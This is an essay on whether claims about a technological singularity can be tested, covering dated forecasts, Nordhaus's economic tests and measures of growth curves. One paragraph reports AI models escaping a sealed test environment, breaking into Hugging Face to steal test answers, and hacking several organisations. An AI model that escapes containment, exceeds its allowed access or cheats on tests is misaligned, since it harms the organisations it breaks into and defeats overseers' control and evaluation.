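The critics' charges therefore apply very unevenly to the different versions of the claim.

| Version | What would refute it | Which charge holds |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity will happen some day | Nothing | Believers can postpone it for ever |
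| The singularity recedes as people approach it | No missed date could | It never arrives |
| Superhuman minds will bring big changes | Superhuman minds that change little | It is vague and has no date |
| Nobody can predict anything about the aftermath | Forecasts that reliably beat chance | It excludes no particular outcome |
| The singularity will save believers from death | Their deaths | The comparison with religion fits best |
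| Machines will surpass people at a stated list of tasks by a stated year | Failure at any of the tasks by then | None |
| One day will match all earlier history on a stated measure by a stated year | Records of that measure | None |

The last two versions are testable, but that does not make them likely. The claim that one day's progress will match all earlier history within a week also passes Popper's test, and it is almost certainly false.

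Confident sceptics also have to say what would change their minds. By Popper's logic, "there will never be a singularity" is like "all swans are white". One singularity would refute it, but no number of years without one can prove it. Walton writes that the singularity is "not going to happen". She compares believers to someone in 1950 who saw that top speeds had risen from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century and expected people to travel faster than light by 1983. The example is a good reason to distrust extrapolating trends, but it doesn't show that this trend will level off before machines surpass people.

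DeBoer's main complaint is that there is too little evidence to predict a singularity with any confidence. This is easier to defend than flatly denying that one will happen, because it doesn't require a forecast. In his title, he goes further and says there is no reason to believe a singularity can happen at all.

Sceptics can also make their view impossible to prove false, by deciding after a machine succeeds at a task that the task never required intelligence. Before 1997 many people thought that only a deep thinker could beat the world chess champion, and after Deep Blue did it many of them decided that chess was just calculation. They may have been right about chess. But a sceptic who wants to avoid the same charge as the believers should name a task that would count as a sign of intelligence, and do so before any machine can perform it.

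## Predictions with dates and signs that can be checked

Some forecasters, both believers and sceptics, have made predictions that others can check against dates, tasks or statistics. A few of the dates have already passed.

### The dated forecasts

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century. None was, but one failed prediction is weak evidence that his odds were unreasonable. If he meant 60%, his squared-error score is 0.36, only a little worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

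Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA essay, wrote that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) stood by that schedule when friends asked whether the singularity was on time.

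Vinge's forecast has not come true yet, but it still could. In his 2007 talk on what might happen without a singularity, he described the creatures he had in mind as surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI is far ahead of people in some dimensions, but people still do better in others, such as choosing what to research.

Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 5% chance on either side of his window, with the other 90% spread evenly over its 26 years. Someone going only by the calendar would have put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 95% when the window opened in 2005, and would put it at about 73% at the end of 2026. That estimate leaves out what AI can now do, which is a reason to raise it, and what AI still cannot do, which is a reason to lower it.

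Kurzweil's two best-known predictions are also still open. His 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes stronger versions, in which an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029 and people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045. A single task that some person can do but no AI can would refute the stronger 2029 prediction. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings, or roughly one every six months between the two dates, but nobody has defined a unit of effective intelligence to measure them.

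In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own past predictions as 86% accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower, so someone other than the forecaster should score predictions.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made two dated predictions in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he expected AI to produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots that do physical work to be common by 2027. The first prediction has come true with AI's mathematical proofs. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Altman has since said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

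In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that there will ever be one moment people call the singularity, and predicts that if there is, it will not come this decade. He also recalls that Elon Musk promised artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, by 2025.

Marcus had named his tests in advance, in a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. The bet listed ten things that AGI should be able to do, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By Marcus's count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most two. He counted before the autumn's mathematical results, so the item on discoveries may need reassessing.

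| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | End of 2000 | Wrong |
| Musk: AGI | 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman: new scientific insights from AI | 2026 | Right |
| Altman: robots commonly do physical work | 2027 | Open |
| Altman: AI does a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus: no singularity this decade | End of the decade | Open |
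| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: humans merge with computers | 2045 | Open |

The only correct forecast so far was made about a year ahead and had the least demanding criterion. Three results are too few to show much about the other six forecasts.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge's 1993 essay also lists symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approaches. One is that automation takes over increasingly skilled jobs until there is true technological unemployment. Automation has moved into more skilled work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, according to Shivam, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI. But there is no mass unemployment, and Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that some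 employers are hiring again because of AI's costs and limitations.

Automation would spread to more skilled jobs even without a singularity, as it has since "computer" was a job title. In the past, people moved on to new kinds of work. Nordhaus describes a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, and argues that automation would win if superintelligent machines took over the work of automating tasks. A more telling sign would therefore be that machines do new occupations from the start. He uses pilots to show how full automation differs from partial automation. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but cutting it from one to none makes productivity per pilot infinite.

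Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster, so that even the most radical would soon be commonplace. The singularity itself is an example. Altman says that ten years ago he and his colleagues discussed it only half seriously, over lunch. When Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X one Sunday in September 2026, the post had 10 million views by the next morning, according to The Next Web (2026). Mistaken ideas spread just as quickly. Marcus mentions a projection about AI from May that drew 1.4 million views and by the summer looked very unlikely to come true. Social media would spread ideas this fast without any superhuman minds, so the speed is almost useless as a sign of the singularity. The time researchers take to put a new idea to use would be a better measure.

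The third symptom was surprise. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably catch even the researchers off guard, while they were "just tweaking some parameters". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* discusses this remark alongside two incidents from July 2026. During a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions during the break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken out of a test and hacked several organisations.

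Neither incident started a runaway. The models were pursuing a goal that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut its models down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the escape on incompetent security. Ordinary software often surprises engineers too, and nobody can tell whether a surprise was decisive until they see what follows.

Vinge expected that, if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of more complex hardware. That did not happen. Nordhaus finds that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Individual chips may have improved more slowly towards the end of that period, but engineers made up for it by running many chips in parallel and writing better software.

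Hardware progress has since slowed. From the trend up to 2016, Nordhaus expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2017, but Frontier, the first machine on the public rankings to do so, arrived in 2022. Jonathan Koomey's processor data also show Moore's law slowing by 2025. Vinge described this kind of slowdown but expected it about twenty years earlier. His reason, that people would fail to automate hardware design, looks wrong, since computers now do much of that work. A singularity could still happen despite slower hardware progress if better software makes up the difference.

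In his 2007 talk, Vinge also said that if the Singularity didn't happen, human engineers would still be writing software. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI is strong evidence against that outcome. He also pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking "where's the Singularity?", which is the nearest he came to saying when people should give up waiting.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He defined it as economic growth of more than 20% a year. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles every 3.8 years. For one day to match all earlier history, it would have to double in a day, about 1,400 times faster.

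His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. In his main example, the amount of labour is fixed, the machines get 10% better each year, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, machines take a growing share of the work. They also produce more machines, so the less the economy relies on labour, the faster it can grow. Growth passes 20% a year around the time owners of capital receive 80% of all income, and it exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

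Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model doesn't require machines to design cleverer machines. Nordhaus was therefore testing for a different route to rapid growth than Vinge had in mind, although both would show up in many of the same statistics.

| What the model predicts | What US data showed up to about 2015 | Nordhaus's verdict |
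|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | σ was close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year from 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | It fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, although the share of computers themselves had begun to fall | Positive |
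| Unmeasured gains in computing raise productivity in other industries | They did not, in most industries | Negative |

For the two positive results, he estimated how long the trends would take to reach levels that could signal a singularity. Capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

The 2015 version of the paper also predicted that the prices of capital goods would fall faster and faster. According to Futurism, the economy met only two of the paper's seven conditions. Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929 and found that the share of money people spent on the goods whose prices fell fastest shrank slightly, which slowed economic growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If that share had grown, those fast-improving industries would have pulled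 up the growth of the whole economy.

His century-long estimates are the weakest part of the study, because he extended straight lines to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. In his model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises in proportion to

(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise sixfold. That requires effective capital per worker to grow about 7,800-fold if σ is 1.25, but only 36-fold if σ is 2. Nordhaus could not tell whether σ was above 1, so his data could hardly rule out a much earlier date.

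More recent US figures fit a singularity a little better but are nowhere near Nordhaus's thresholds. Output per hour grew by an average of 2% to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with a little over 1% in the 2010s, but it had grown as fast around 2000. Workers' share of business output fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. The remaining 46% or so went to capital, which is close to Nordhaus's trend, though the comparison is rough because statisticians have revised the older figures.

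The evidence from prices is mixed. AI performance has become far cheaper, but the rent on at least one widely used chip has risen. Heavy spending on data centres must be raising information capital's share of investment, but companies are spending in the hope of future profits, and the share would also rise at this stage of a boom that later ended in losses.

### The announcements of 2026

Several heads of AI companies now describe the singularity as something already under way. Musk had been saying since January that it had begun, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and he wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. Three days later, a podcast released an interview in which Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills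 of the singularity" and called current AI agents a dress rehearsal.

Marcus replied that none of them had defined the word. He went through the usual definitions and found that AI met none of them. Machines do not surpass people at everything, people have not merged with computers, and technology has not escaped control, since companies could switch it off. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was safer.

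In comments reported by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compared reaching the singularity to crossing a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller would not notice. He saw only the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, because current systems cannot keep learning from experience. Working with one, he said, is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If people living through the crossing really cannot notice it, announcements that it has or hasn't happened are very weak evidence. But people can check whether AI systems have become able to keep learning from experience.

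Huang has given two dates, six months apart, for the arrival of AGI. In January, according to TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer*, he said that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "god AI". In March he said that AGI had effectively been achieved. In the summer, according to The Week, he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". In September he announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a post that also mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. His dismissals are consistent with his claims about AGI if AGI means matching people and a singularity means far surpassing them.

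Each of these claims needs something more before anyone can check it:

- **Altman** says there was no single tipping point, so he would have to name a measure and a level on it that AI has passed. The share of OpenAI's research projects that AI completes without human direction would do. His forecast for March 2028 needs a number in place of "significant fraction".
- **Musk** supported his claim by saying that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic. He would have to list the abilities that matter and say how many of them AI must have.
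- **Hassabis** would have to say how long the foothills last. If AI has not reached some stated ability by a stated year, they were only hills.
- **Huang** would have to publish a list of tasks, as Marcus and Brundage did, and let someone who does not sell chips do the marking.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own announcement, because Altman had given a date as late as 2028 for AI even to contribute significantly to OpenAI's research. Altman's 2025 essay was also more careful than the podcast. It described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished this from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. Axios likewise reports that people still choose the research goals.

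### Telling the curves apart

Noahpinion doubts that anyone could tell an intelligence explosion from the progress people already see, since nobody calls even AI's recent leap in mathematics an explosion. Measuring doubling times is one way to tell the two apart.

On a simple hyperbolic curve, if the doubling time takes two years to halve, it should halve again in about one more year. On an exponential curve the doubling time stays constant, and on a logistic curve it grows, roughly doubling by the time the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

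A single halving could be a one-time gain, and even two in a row can mislead. Shivam reports that the gaps between Anthropic's major models fell from 444 days to 186 and then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, infinitely many models would have appeared within the next 49 days, but the gaps in 2026 have averaged about 60 days. Release dates are also a poor measure because companies decide what counts as a new model.

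METR's task lengths are a better sign. The longest task that AI could complete at least half the time grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months.

The table applies the same rule to five measures. "Twice" means the second halving takes about half as long as the first, and an exponential result should hold for at least five years. The ranges are judgements about how much noise to allow, and a result between them would not settle the question. The measures could also give different results, since AI models might improve along a steep curve while the economy does not.

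| Measure | Recent value | Favours a vertical curve | Favours an exponential | Favours levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the tasks AI can complete | 3 months | Halves twice, to about 3 weeks | Stays between 2 and 4 months | Rises above 6 months |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, relative to the pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Doubles twice, to nearly 8 times, the second time in half as long | Stays between 1.4 and 2.6 times | Falls below 1 |
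| Time AI needs, without people, to build a successor twice as capable | AI cannot yet do this | Shrinks by at least a third each time, for four generations | Changes by less than a tenth each time | Grows by at least a third each time |
| Time for the cost of computing to halve | 11 months (average for 1940–2014) | Halves twice, to under 3 months | Stays between 8 and 15 months | Rises above 22 months |
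| Doubling time of the world economy | About 20 years | Halves twice, to 5 years | Stays between 15 and 27 years | Rises above 40 years |
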